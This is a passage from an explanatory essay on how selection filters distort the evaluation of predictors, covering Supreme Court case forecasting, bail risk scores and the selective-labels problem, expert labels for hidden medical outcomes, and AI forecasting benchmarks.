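| Apparent win rate, with settlements on the record left out | 60% | 23% |

The claims are as strong as before, but a model trained on the later cases would rate them as weak. If lawyers then turned such clients away, fewer of these claims would reach court, and there would be less evidence that the model was wrong.

*Will Robot Judges Change Litigation and Settlement Outcomes?* (Casey and Niblett, 2020) considers algorithms that help or replace judges, including algorithms that copy earlier decisions. If such an algorithm made mistakes about disputes that seldom reached court, those mistakes could become rulings, and litigants would settle with those rulings in mind.

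Much less evidence exists on how litigants would respond to forecasts. In *AI can now resolve commercial disputes* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2025), a mediator reports giving a language model the papers from twelve anonymised disputes. After the mediator had refined the prompts, the model proposed a figure within 10% of the real settlement every time. But all twelve disputes had already settled, and the parties had never seen the model's figure. To find out whether forecasts cause settlements, researchers would have to give forecasts to the parties in randomly chosen lawsuits and compare the outcomes with those of lawsuits in which nobody received one. They would also need to ask the parties how each case ended, because the docket often would not show it.

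## The US Supreme Court: a docket chosen by its judges

Parties settle many ordinary lawsuits before a judge decides them. Cases at the US Supreme Court have passed that filter and a second one, because the justices choose which cases to hear. They mostly choose cases in which they go on to overturn the lower court. In recent terms, a predictor that always chose reversal would have been right about 70% of the time.

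### From a lost appeal to a hearing

Suppose a warehouse worker sues her employer for unpaid overtime and loses at trial and again on appeal. Most people in her position stop there, but she can file a petition for a writ of certiorari, which asks the Supreme Court to review the ruling. She is then the petitioner, and her employer is the respondent. The Court hears the case only if at least four of the nine justices vote to hear it.

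According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025), litigants filed 41,824 appeals in the regional federal courts of appeals in the year to September 2025 and 3,856 cases in the Supreme Court during its 2024 term, which began in October 2024. The *Harvard Law Review*'s annual count, *The Statistics* (2025), shows that the justices considered 4,021 petitions that term and granted 68, or 1.7%. They granted 4.7% of petitions from people who paid the filing fee and 0.2% of those from people who could not afford it.

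The justices tend to take cases that they suspect the lower court got wrong because affirming a ruling is rarely worth their time, as Stiglitz explains in *The Predictable Court* (2026). In the 2024 term they decided 59 certiorari cases with full opinions, reversing 31 rulings, vacating (cancelling) 13 and affirming 15. Forecasters usually count a vacated ruling as a reversal, which makes the reversal rate 75%. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* gives an average of 71.4% since 2007, ranging from 63% to 82% in single terms. The federal courts of appeals, which must decide most of the cases that reach them, reversed only 7.9% in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts.

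If the justices heard all of 4,000 petitions and reversed 8% of the rulings, they would reverse 320 and affirm 3,680. If they instead heard only 48 of the 320 and 16 of the 3,680, they would reverse 75% of the cases they heard, although they would agree with the lower court in 92% of the full set. In this example, they are about 35 times as likely to hear a case they would reverse as one they would affirm. The 8% is a guess, because the Court does not rule on who was right when it refuses a petition.

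Weighting the decided cases would not recover the true figure. Each unpaid petition the justices granted would have to stand for 663 petitions, and each paid one for about 21. Even then, the weights would fail for the same reason as in the dashcam example. The hidden fact here is the justices' opinion of the case, and the justices also decide the result.

The worker's chance of winning therefore depends on when she asks. Once the justices have agreed to hear her case, it is about 75%, going by the base rate. On the day she files, it is 1.7% × 75%, or about 1.3%. She could also win by a short order without a full opinion, which is how the Court vacated 73 rulings in the 2024 term. If a test set included those orders, the lower court's ruling would have been reversed or vacated in 89% of cases, and always guessing "reverse" would look even more accurate.

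### What 70% accuracy is worth

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model's forecasts with those of legal experts for cases in the 2002 term. The model used six facts about each case: the court it came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner, the type of respondent, whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner raised a constitutional claim. The experts, 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, forecast only cases in their own fields, before oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question both sides' lawyers.

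The model predicted 75% of cases correctly and the experts 59%, or 66% if the experts on each case took a vote. The model and the experts were about equally good at predicting individual justices' votes (67% to 68%), but the model did better on the moderate justices. The experts may have ignored the base rate. If the 2002 term resembled any term since 2007, a typical expert would have done better by always answering "reverse".

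Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, objected that this model works only while the same nine justices sit together. Their own model covers every term from 1816 to 2015 and correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of justices' votes. The Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings* repeated these figures in April 2026, after Justice Sotomayor said that AI forecasts showed the justices to be "way too predictable".

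A score of 70% on modern cases would not be evidence of predictive skill, because always guessing "reverse" does as well. That baseline is less fair for judging an average score over two centuries. Congress gave the justices control over most of their docket only in 1925, so the reversal rate may have been quite different before then.

Stiglitz made a fairer comparison by retraining both older methods and testing them on the 2024 term alongside a new model. The new model is a version of Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, that Stiglitz trained further on about 1,000 decisions from 2010 to 2023. Its inputs are features that other language models extracted from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. It does not use press commentary or the date of the decision. It estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse,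 and a simulation combines the nine probabilities into one for the case.

| Forecast for the 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Ruger and colleagues' method, retrained | 68% | 72% |
| Katz and colleagues' method, retrained | 68% | 75% |
| The same, using only facts known at oral argument | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Human crowd | about 80% | 76% |

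In predicting case outcomes, neither older method clearly beat always guessing "reverse." The new model did, but narrowly. It was right about 46 of 56 cases, and the guess was right about 41. Stiglitz's figures imply that the model forecast only nine affirmances and was right about seven of them. It forecast reversal in the other 47 cases, as the guess did, so its whole advantage comes from those nine. If these nine forecasts were no better than coin flips, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would still occur about 18% of the time.

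The vote figures are more reliable because they cover about 500 votes, although the nine votes in a case are far from independent. Hints of the results could also have leaked into the inputs if any of the language models that extracted the features had already seen news of the 2024 decisions.

Stiglitz reports a Brier score of 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases, and compares the first with 0.35 for a forecaster who is always certain of a reversal. That forecaster is easy to beat because it is overconfident. Giving every justice a 65% chance of voting to reverse would score 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.23, and giving every case a 73% chance of reversal would score 0.20. The model is therefore about a quarter better than the base rate on votes and a fifth better on cases.

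### The crowd's good and bad years

The human crowd in the table consists of players of FantasySCOTUS, a free online game in which people forecast each justice's vote. Their combined forecast was right in 76% of 55 cases in the 2024 term, according to *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, Back-to-Back Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS*, on the same blog, gives the scores for the previous three terms. The table compares the crowd's scores with Ballotpedia's reversal rates, which cover a slightly different set of decisions.

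| Term | Always "reverse" | Crowd | Crowd's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 82% | 81% | −1 point |
| 2022 | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| 2023 | 71% | 83% | 12 points |
| 2024 | 75% | 76% | 2 points |

The crowd was more accurate in 2021 (81%) than in 2022 (75%), but it did no better than guessing from the base rate in 2021 and clearly better in 2022. Stiglitz's model beat the crowd in a term when the crowd did little better than the base rate. In 2023 the crowd did far better, and Stiglitz cites another team whose language models were right in 76% to 82% of that term's cases, slightly behind the crowd.

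The FantasySCOTUS crowd can also change its forecasts until the Court releases its decision, which may be months after oral argument, when the forecast from Stiglitz's model must be final.

### Forecasts as a test of Priest and Klein

Stiglitz also uses the model to test the theory that close cases are the ones that reach court. The usual test is whether win rates are near 50%, but petitioners would win about half of 100 cases if every case were a coin flip, and also if 50 petitioners were sure to win and 50 were sure to lose. Only the first set of cases fits the theory, which is about the chance of winning that the parties faced when they decided whether to settle. A calibrated forecast comes closer to that chance than the result does.

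In the 2024 term, the model's forecasts averaged a 65% chance of reversal, and most lay between about 50% and 80%. Very few cases looked like sure winners, and even fewer looked like sure losers. The forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from a bell curve with a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 15 points. Stiglitz concludes that the results largely support Priest and Klein, and attributes the average above 50% to the justices' preference for cases they want to reverse.

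The reasoning about win rates is sound, but a model with little information also gives middling probabilities. Suppose good lawyers could tell in advance that the Court would certainly reverse in 73 of 100 cases and certainly affirm in the other 27. A model that could not tell these cases apart would do best to give each one a 73% chance of reversal. It would be perfectly calibrated and its forecasts would have no tails, although no case was close. Calibration therefore cannot show whether the cases were uncertain or the model lacked information. Stiglitz considers a version of this problem when comparing areas of law, but thinks it unlikely for a large model trained on text about every area.

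The model correctly forecast only one of the six cases in which the justices unanimously affirmed, which suggests that it missed things. According to Stiglitz, these cases gave the model only weak clues, so it defaulted to the usual result, reversal.

The model also seems to have been too cautious. Whenever it was at least 75% sure, it was right. If the forecasts followed the bell curve, there were about 14 such cases, with an average confidence of 84%, and a calibrated model would usually get about two of them wrong. A calibrated forecast of p has an expected squared error of p × (1 − p), which averages about 0.205 over that bell curve. The model's Brier score was 0.16, so the results matched its forecasts more closely than its own probabilities implied. With 56 cases, this could still be luck. If it is not, the true chances were more spread out than the forecasts, and more of the cases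 were nearly certain.

Kirill Muzyka, who won the FantasySCOTUS contest that term, did much better on votes, scoring 4,840 of 4,950 points. At ten points a vote, that works out to 484 of 495 votes. Some of those forecasts may have been made late, and Muzyka was the best of many players, but the score is still hard to reconcile with a docket made up mostly of coin flips.

The model also forecasts from information that the parties lacked when they decided not to settle. The warehouse worker and her employer made that decision years before the Supreme Court argument, so they could not have known what the justices would ask. When Stiglitz retrained the model without oral argument, it was right in 71% of cases, one case fewer than always guessing "reverse" would have gotten right. Even that version had access to the briefs that the parties filed after the justices took the case.

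But this does not explain the thin tails. New information tends to spread calibrated forecasts out. If ten cases each have a 65% chance of reversal before argument, the hearing might move five to 85% and five to 45%. If the parties knew no more than the model, their earlier forecasts should have been even more bunched together. The objection is instead that the parties' probabilities differed from the model's, and that the parties also knew things that were in no brief.

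Stiglitz also has no forecasts for cases that ended earlier. Under the theory, cases in court are closer than those that settled, so a test needs both groups. Without the settled cases, we cannot tell whether the parties or the justices produced the pattern. The justices often take cases when lower courts have disagreed about a point of law, which would fill the docket with hard cases even if the parties had litigated at random.

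Many of the litigants also differ from those Priest and Klein had in mind. In the 2024 term, governments were involved in 34 of the 47 civil cases from federal courts that the justices decided with full opinions. An agency defending a regulation has no obvious sum to offer in settlement, and the ruling will apply to it in every later case. Stiglitz allows for unequal stakes and suggests them as a reason why criminal cases had the lowest average forecast (54%), since a defendant facing prison may pursue a weak claim that a company would drop. But that average covers only ten cases.

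Stiglitz proposes a better test, in which a model uses only information available in every appeal to forecast outcomes both for cases that the Supreme Court decided and for cases that ended in the lower courts. This comparison would be useful, but researchers could check the model's calibration only on the cases that the Court decided, and would have to assume that it also held for the others.

### Right about the votes, wrong about the case

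In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four general language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on every case argued in the 2025 term. They found that ordinary performance measures overstated the models' skill. Much of the accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' usual ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the case. The models also predicted ideologically divided decisions too often, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

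Counting votes can hide this kind of error. If a model forecasts that the six conservative justices will outvote the three liberals to reverse, and all nine vote to reverse, the model gets six of nine votes and the winner right although it misjudged the case. If two of the conservatives instead join the liberals, the Court affirms 5–4, and the model gets seven of nine votes right but the winner wrong. Feldman (2026) makes the same distinction in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* A rule that always picks the petitioner can get many winners right without explaining how any justice votes.

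An informal test on the 2024 term showed the same tendency. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes giving a chatbot the briefs from each case. The chatbot forecast a 6–3 split in 42% of cases and a unanimous ruling in 21%. The actual figures were 15% and 42%. In the 2025 term, 28.8% of decisions were 6–3, according to News From The States. A model that predicted 6–3 splits at the same high rate every year would look better on the 2025 term than on the 2024 term, even if its analysis of individual cases had not improved.

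*Chatrie v. United States* concerned police requests for the phone-location records of everyone near a crime. After oral argument, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to side with the police, but they ruled 6–3 that obtaining the defendant's records was a search. Before the ruling, National Law Review published a test in which three legal AI tools read the case documents and all forecast a reversal. The tools did better than the reporters, but the base rate alone would also have suggested a reversal, so one case like this provides almost no evidence of how well the tools predict outcomes.

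### Contests about famous cases

Some contests add a third filter by asking only about well-known cases. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, run with *The Economist*, invited people to compete with language models on some of the term's "most consequential" cases. Selecting questions this way affects forecasting tests in general, but for the Supreme Court there is some evidence about whether it raises or lowers scores.

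The Court tends to release its most controversial decisions in June. Testing Stiglitz's model only on the June cases would have raised its accuracy from 82% to 90%. The model was right in only 67% of the cases from March to May. It was right in eight of the nine cases decided 6–3, but in only six of ten decided 7–2. Muzyka likewise found technical cases about the wording of statutes harder to predict than famous constitutional ones, because the justices often come to them without firm views.

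Famous cases are not always easier to predict, though. The language models in Stillwell and Harrington's study misjudged politically charged cases in particular, at least in predicting how the justices would divide. A contest may therefore overstate a model's accuracy if it scores predictions of who will win, and understate it if it scores predictions of the exact vote.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, also attract the most money for famous cases. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi staked more than $10 million on whether the Court would uphold President Trump's global tariffs. On the morning of the argument in November 2025, the price implied about a 40% chance that the government would win, and afterwards about 25%. The government lost in February 2026. One outcome isn't enough to judge whether 25% was accurate, and there are too few large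 markets of this kind to test their calibration.

Contests also usually drop cases that end without a ruling. In the 2024 term the justices dismissed three cases they had agreed to hear, and neither FantasySCOTUS nor Stiglitz counted them. A dismissal leaves the lower court's decision in place, so the petitioner loses. Counting them as losses lowers the reversal rate from 73% (41 of 56 cases) to 69% (41 of 59).

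## Bail decisions: scoring a predictor when an earlier decision hides the outcome

Supreme Court justices choose their cases and then decide the outcomes, whereas a bail judge's choice determines only whether anyone will see the outcome, which depends on the defendant. After an arrest in the United States, a judge can release the defendant on a promise to return for trial, require a deposit of money first (bail), or keep the defendant in jail. Many courts now give the judge a computed score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. To test such a score, researchers need to know how defendants behave when free, but they can observe this only for those who were released.

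*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. If a judge releases someone who then disappears, the error is on record, but nobody can see the error of jailing someone who would have come back. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* suggests that this difference may make judges harsher.

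Judges also act on information missing from the data. Suppose that half of the defendants with a certain record have relatives in the courtroom, and that no database records this. If all these defendants were released, 10% of those with relatives present and 50% of the others would miss court, for an overall rate of 30%. If a judge releases 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, only about 24% of the released defendants will miss court. A model trained on the released defendants learns the 24% rate, just as the model in the dashcam example learned the win rate of tried cases.

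### Five guesses about the same defendants

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) used 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020 to measure how much results depend on what researchers assume about jailed defendants. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died, so the recorded outcome doesn't show what they would have done if released.

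Steging and Zbiegień trained three kinds of model on five versions of the data. One kept the records as they were, as if every jailed defendant would have come back, and another assumed that none would have. A third dropped the jailed defendants, a fourth weighted the released ones to stand in for them, and a fifth gave each jailed defendant the outcome of similar released ones. On cases with a usable outcome, all fifteen combinations scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. But the predicted risks varied a good deal with the assumption, sometimes more than with the kind of model, so a test on visible outcomes could hardly distinguish models that would treat the same defendant differently.

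### Hiding a verdict takes two people

A settlement hides the verdict a trial would have produced, much as a jail order hides how a defendant would have behaved if released. In both settings, the people who decide know things that are not in the record. Lera and colleagues make this point about their own forecasts, which cannot include what the parties know privately.

Unlike a bail decision, which a judge makes alone, a settlement requires both sides to agree. Either side can bring about a verdict by refusing to settle, so which cases are tried depends on the private information of both sides.

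The direction of selection is harder to guess in lawsuits than in bail decisions. If a judge tries to jail the riskiest defendants, those jailed, whose outcomes are hidden, will probably be riskier than released defendants with the same record. Settlement can hide strong claims or weak ones, depending on who knows more and who has more to lose. Bail also has an advantage for researchers, because many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and judges differ greatly in severity. According to a guide to such research co-written by the economist Emily Leslie, criminologists in 1932 compared New Jersey trial judges who received cases at random. The most severe imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%.

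### Contraction step by step

Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges to build a test called contraction. It compares a model with a strict judge, using only the outcomes of defendants whom a lenient judge released.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 randomly assigned defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, and 180 of those miss court. The strict judge releases 700, and 120 of those miss court. A researcher wants to know whether a model could also release 700 defendants but have fewer than 120 miss court.

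The researcher starts with the lenient judge's 900 released defendants and has the model, trained on other cases, rank them by risk. To reach the strict judge's release rate r, the model must jail this many more:

(1 − r) × 1,000 − 100 = 0.3 × 1,000 − 100 = 200

The lenient judge had already jailed 100 of the defendants. The researcher removes the 200 riskiest from the list and counts how many of the remaining 700 missed court. Suppose 85 did.

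| | Released | Missed court | Failure rate (share of all 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 | 18% |
| Strict judge | 700 | 120 | 12% |
| Lenient judge, with 200 more jailed by the model | 700 | 85 | 8.5% |

The release rates have to match, because any judge could reach a failure rate of zero by jailing everyone. The method needs no hidden outcomes because the model only jails people who had been released. Someone in jail cannot miss court, so the researcher knows how jailing them would have changed the failure rate.

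### Where contraction can go wrong

The comparison assumes the two judges see similar defendants. If the lenient judge works a shift that brings in mostly minor offences, the defendants she releases will be safer and the model will look better than it is. Even with random assignment, chance would typically move the example's 3.5-point gap by more than a point either way.

Contraction also requires the lenient judge to release at least as large a share of defendants as the policy being tested. It cannot test a policy of releasing 95% of defendants if no judge releases more than 90%. The data must also include enough of the lenient judge's defendants, since the other judges' defendants serve only as the comparison.

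A less obvious problem is that the method leaves the 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed in jail, so it scores the model and the judge together. On its own, the model might jail only 60 of them, along with the 240 riskiest people on the released list. Suppose 72 of the other 660 people on that list missed court. The model would also release 40 people whom the judge jailed, and anywhere from none to all of them might have missed court. The model's own failure rate is therefore between 7.2% and 11.2%. In this example it beats the strict judge either way, but if the model disagreed more with the lenient judge, the range could easily include the strict judge's 12%.

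Finally, release is not as clear a category as the method requires. *Triage Score* (2026) notes that a defendant may stay in jail even after a judge orders release, because of another charge or because immigration officials want to begin deportation. Other defendants pay their bail and go home.

### New York and its critics

The same five researchers made the method widely known with *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. Some of its evidence needs no correction for selection. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court. The best-known result comes from a simulation in which the model decided whom to jail. Crime could fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail could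 fall by up to 41.9% with the same amount of crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing a court date, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.

These two figures depend on more than contraction. The simulation lets the model release people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how those people would have behaved. If judges were good at spotting unrecorded signs of danger, these estimates would be too favourable. Contraction served as a check because it avoids this estimation, but it can only show what happens when a model makes lenient judges stricter.

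Judges may also have aims that the model leaves out. A judge may worry more about violence than missed hearings, or about jailing too many people of one race. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This answers only the objections they could measure. A judge who releases a single parent despite some risk of a missed hearing may be making a trade-off rather than a mistake, and the data do not show which.

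Another objection is that judges make the decisions and may ignore a model's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of the hearings, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a simple formula based on age and criminal history.

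When defendants are randomly assigned to judges with or without the score, researchers can estimate the difference in mistakes between the two groups without knowing the total in either. Suppose each group of judges sees 1,000 defendants, jails 250 and releases 750. Without the score, 150 of the released defendants miss court, and with it 130 do. Let T be the unknown number in each group who would miss court if everyone were released, which should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Judges without the score jailed T − 150 of these people, so the other 250 − (T − 150) = 400 − T people they jailed were held needlessly. Adding the 150 wrong releases gives 550 − T mistakes. The same calculation for judges with the score gives 510 − T, which is 40 fewer mistakes, whatever T is.

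In the real trial, the score made no significant difference. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of 943 hearings without the score and in 76% of 948 hearings with it, and the rate of mistakes did not change. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of such research, likewise finds at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the score would do if it replaced the judge. They could calculate only a range, because the score would have released some people whom the judge did not. Those people accounted for 9.4% of the hearings held without the score. Each could add one mistake to the score's total or remove one, so the range is twice as wide, 18.8 points, if both kinds of mistake count equally. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the researchers could narrow the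 range by using both halves of the trial. They took the defendants who behaved well from whichever half showed more of them, and the defendants who did not from whichever half showed more of those. This gives a tighter range than the method Lakkaraju and colleagues had proposed, which relies on the most lenient decision-maker alone.

Even so, the score alone did significantly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, and a large language model also did worse. These results do not refute the New York study, because the Wisconsin formula is much cruder than a model trained on hundreds of thousands of cases. It was also harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail in 36.5% of hearings where the judge imposed it in 25.2%. Many of its mistakes were recommendations for unnecessary bail, which a comparison at equal release rates would have reduced. The Wisconsin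 trial is better evidence about what happens when a court adopts a tool, while the New York study is better evidence about how much information the records contain. The *Triage Score* paper describes a second trial of the same formula, in Utah.

### Learning from judges who disagree

Contraction uses the judges' disagreement in a rather improvised way. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, asked what it can reveal in principle. They treat the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, something that affects whether an outcome becomes visible but has no other connection with the outcome. Under an additional assumption, the true chance of missing court for defendants with a given record is

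P(miss | record) = Cov(release × miss, judge | record) / Cov(release, judge | record)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two things vary together. With two judges, this is the difference in the number of missed court dates divided by the difference in the number of releases. Return to the defendants with and without relatives in the courtroom. Of 100 such defendants, the judge described earlier releases 70, and 17 miss court. A stricter judge releases 70% of those with relatives and 30% of the others, so 50 go free and 11 miss court. The formula gives (17 − 11)/(70 − 50) = 30%, which is the true rate, although neither judge's released defendants show it.

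The formula works here because relatives add 40 points to the chance of release with both judges. Now suppose the more lenient judge pays no attention to relatives and releases 70% of everyone. Then 21 of her defendants miss court, and the formula gives (21 − 11)/20 = 50%, which is far too high. In general, the formula requires that the gap between the judges' release rates not vary with unrecorded facts that also predict the outcome. This condition also holds if the record contains everything that matters, or if the unrecorded facts that sway judges are unrelated to risk. Chen and colleagues consider it too strong for most real settings.

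Without the exact formula's assumption, random assignment yields only a range. In the original example, the lenient judge saw 17 of 100 defendants miss court and jailed 30, so the rate of missing court for all 100 is between 17% and 47%. With more judges, the low and high ends of the range can come from different judges. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to do as well as possible in the worst case within the range. They tested this on 10,459 home loans with known repayments, hiding some outcomes through ten simulated loan officers. Their method was more accurate than training on the visible loans, and its advantage grew as the officers relied more on hidden facts. It outperformed the exact formula even when the formula's assumption was true, perhaps because the formula's ratio is hard to estimate.

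*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses the same idea to calculate bounds on what would happen if the strictest 90% of New York City judges had to release as many defendants as the most lenient 10%.

All these methods need judges to keep disagreeing about whom to release. If every judge followed the same risk tool, no judge would release the people whom the others jailed, and the tool would be retrained only on the outcomes of people it had recommended releasing. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which such retraining always pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, whether or not that suits the whole population. More than 60% of Americans live in places that use risk tools in criminal justice, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*.

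### Experts where no outcome exists

Disagreement among judges doesn't help evaluate predictions for defendants whom every judge jails. In New Hampshire, for example, someone arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. For such cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) use the experts' shared decision as the label. Doing this with child-abuse hotline data hardly changed overall performance, because there were few calls that staff were nearly certain to reject. In a partly artificial version of the data with many such calls, a model trained only on visible outcomes did badly, and the usual test on visible outcomes did not reveal the problem.

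That approach requires knowing when experts agree, but most records hold only one expert's decision per case. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues therefore train a model to predict the experts' decisions and measure how much each expert's past decisions influence each prediction. If the model is confident and its confidence comes from many experts' decisions, they infer that the experts would agree. If it comes from only one or two experts, they use the observed outcomes instead. They warn that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a prejudice, and that the data alone cannot rule this out.

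In medicine, researchers can ask experts to estimate a hidden outcome. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient whom they expect not to recover. The patient dies, and nobody learns whether the doctors were right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, published in August 2026, covers 2,497 comatose cardiac arrest patients from one hospital registry, of whom 1,429 had no usable outcome. Three to five experts read a summary of each of those cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

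The table compares three of the models. The first learned only from patients with known outcomes, and the others also learned from the experts' estimates.

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Decision trees, with expert estimates | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16 points |
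| Neural network, matched closely to experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The models have almost identical AUCs. But the first gave patients with unknown outcomes a chance of recovery that was, on average, 41 percentage points higher than the experts' estimates. The last agreed with the experts by giving nearly everyone a low chance, including patients who recovered. Its Brier score of 0.407 is much worse than the 0.218 obtained by predicting 68%, the average recovery rate among patients with known outcomes, for each of those patients. The second model is a more sensible compromise.

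Nobody can say which model is right about the 1,429, because the experts' estimates are opinions. The experts probably became pessimistic by working in hospitals that also withdrew treatment early, so a model that matches their estimates may repeat a past error. The study does show that models can score well on the visible outcomes and still make very different predictions for the hidden ones, as in the Pennsylvania bail cases.

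### What lawsuits could borrow

Insurers offer the closest parallel to judges. A company's claims handlers differ in how readily they settle, and the handler who takes the most claims to trial produces the most verdicts, just as the most lenient judge releases the most defendants whose outcomes can be observed. A researcher could imitate contraction by using a model to choose some of that handler's tried claims to treat as settled, then comparing the total cost with that of a handler who settles more. A jailed defendant adds nothing to the failure rate, but a settlement costs money, so the researcher would have to estimate the price of each extra settlement.

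The larger obstacle is that no insurer takes enough claims to trial to be the equivalent of a lenient bail judge. New York courts adjudicated about 1.3% of the claims in the closing statements. Even if one handler took 20 of 100 similar claims to trial and plaintiffs won 8, the win rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 8% to 88%, because the other 80 outcomes would be unknown.

Comparing handlers could still provide some information about the claims that one would settle and another would try. This requires that the insurer assign claims at random or by strict rotation, and that the handler affect the verdict only through the choice to settle. The second condition is doubtful, since a handler who likes to fight may also hire better lawyers. It is also doubtful for judges who press parties to settle, because the judge who fails to get a settlement often presides over the trial.

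Court-appointed mediators are more promising because they leave the case when talks fail. Suppose a court randomly sends 500 similar lawsuits to each of two mediators. With the first mediator, 200 cases go to trial and plaintiffs win 90. With the second, 150 go to trial and plaintiffs win 60. If every case that the first mediator settles would also have settled with the second, the first mediator's 50 extra trials are cases that would settle only with the second. Plaintiffs won 30 of those 50, or 60%, compared with 40% of the second mediator's trials, so a predictor trained on the second mediator's trials would undervalue the claims that settle only with that mediator.

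The estimate would be very rough, however. Its standard error is about 19 percentage points with 500 cases for each mediator, and about 6 with 5,000 each. It also describes only the cases where the choice of mediator affects whether there is a verdict, not the 300 that settle even with the first. A court running this study would need to record which mediator it assigned to each case, what the file contained on the day of assignment, and whether a verdict followed. It would not need to know whether the plaintiffs settled or dropped the other cases, so the unrecorded settlements that distort docket data would do little harm.

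In a few lawsuits, the court chooses which cases go to trial. American federal courts often group thousands of similar claims, for example over one drug, and hold a handful of "bellwether" trials to show both sides what juries think. Some courts pick these cases at random, according to *Estimating the Impact of Case Management in MDLs* (2025). If the parties did not settle the chosen cases before trial, random selection would give verdicts that the parties had not filtered, rather like those of the English juries that ruled on settled prosecutions. But there are few such trials, and choosing cases at random may change how parties behave. In the study, random selection was associated with a drop of 2.6 percentage points in the monthly chance of settlement in these groups of claims.

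Expert estimates would be easier to collect, since insurers already hold the files. The doctors who reviewed malpractice claims did something similar, although they knew how each claim had ended. Researchers could improve on this by giving lawyers a mixture of settled and tried files with the outcomes removed and asking them to estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. They could then measure each lawyer's calibration on the tried files and use it to adjust the estimates for the settled ones. This would assume that lawyers misjudge both kinds of file in the same way, which researchers could not confirm from the verdicts.

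## AI benchmarks made from filtered outcomes

An AI benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which researchers compare models. Its builders choose tasks to test models, whereas litigants and bail judges select cases for other reasons. The builders want hard tasks with answers a computer can check, and both aims exclude many tasks. Because they apply these filters themselves, they could record what they removed, which courts cannot do for disputes that settle. The filters affect scores differently in forecasting tests, coding tests and exam questions chosen because earlier models failed them.

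### Questions that somebody thought worth asking

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, runs contests between people and AI systems. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, models forecast most of the site's open questions, professional forecasters answer some of them, and both get scores once the outcomes are known. Metaculus reports that 173 forecasting bots competed in the spring 2026 contest on 297 scored questions about events between January and May.

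Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots effectively tied in the summer contest, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

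Question writers look for events about which informed people are unsure, so they do not ask whether a supermarket will open tomorrow. The questions are therefore not a random sample of future events. They resemble the close cases that go to trial in Priest and Klein's model, and a forecaster will usually have a worse Brier score on them than on events in general.

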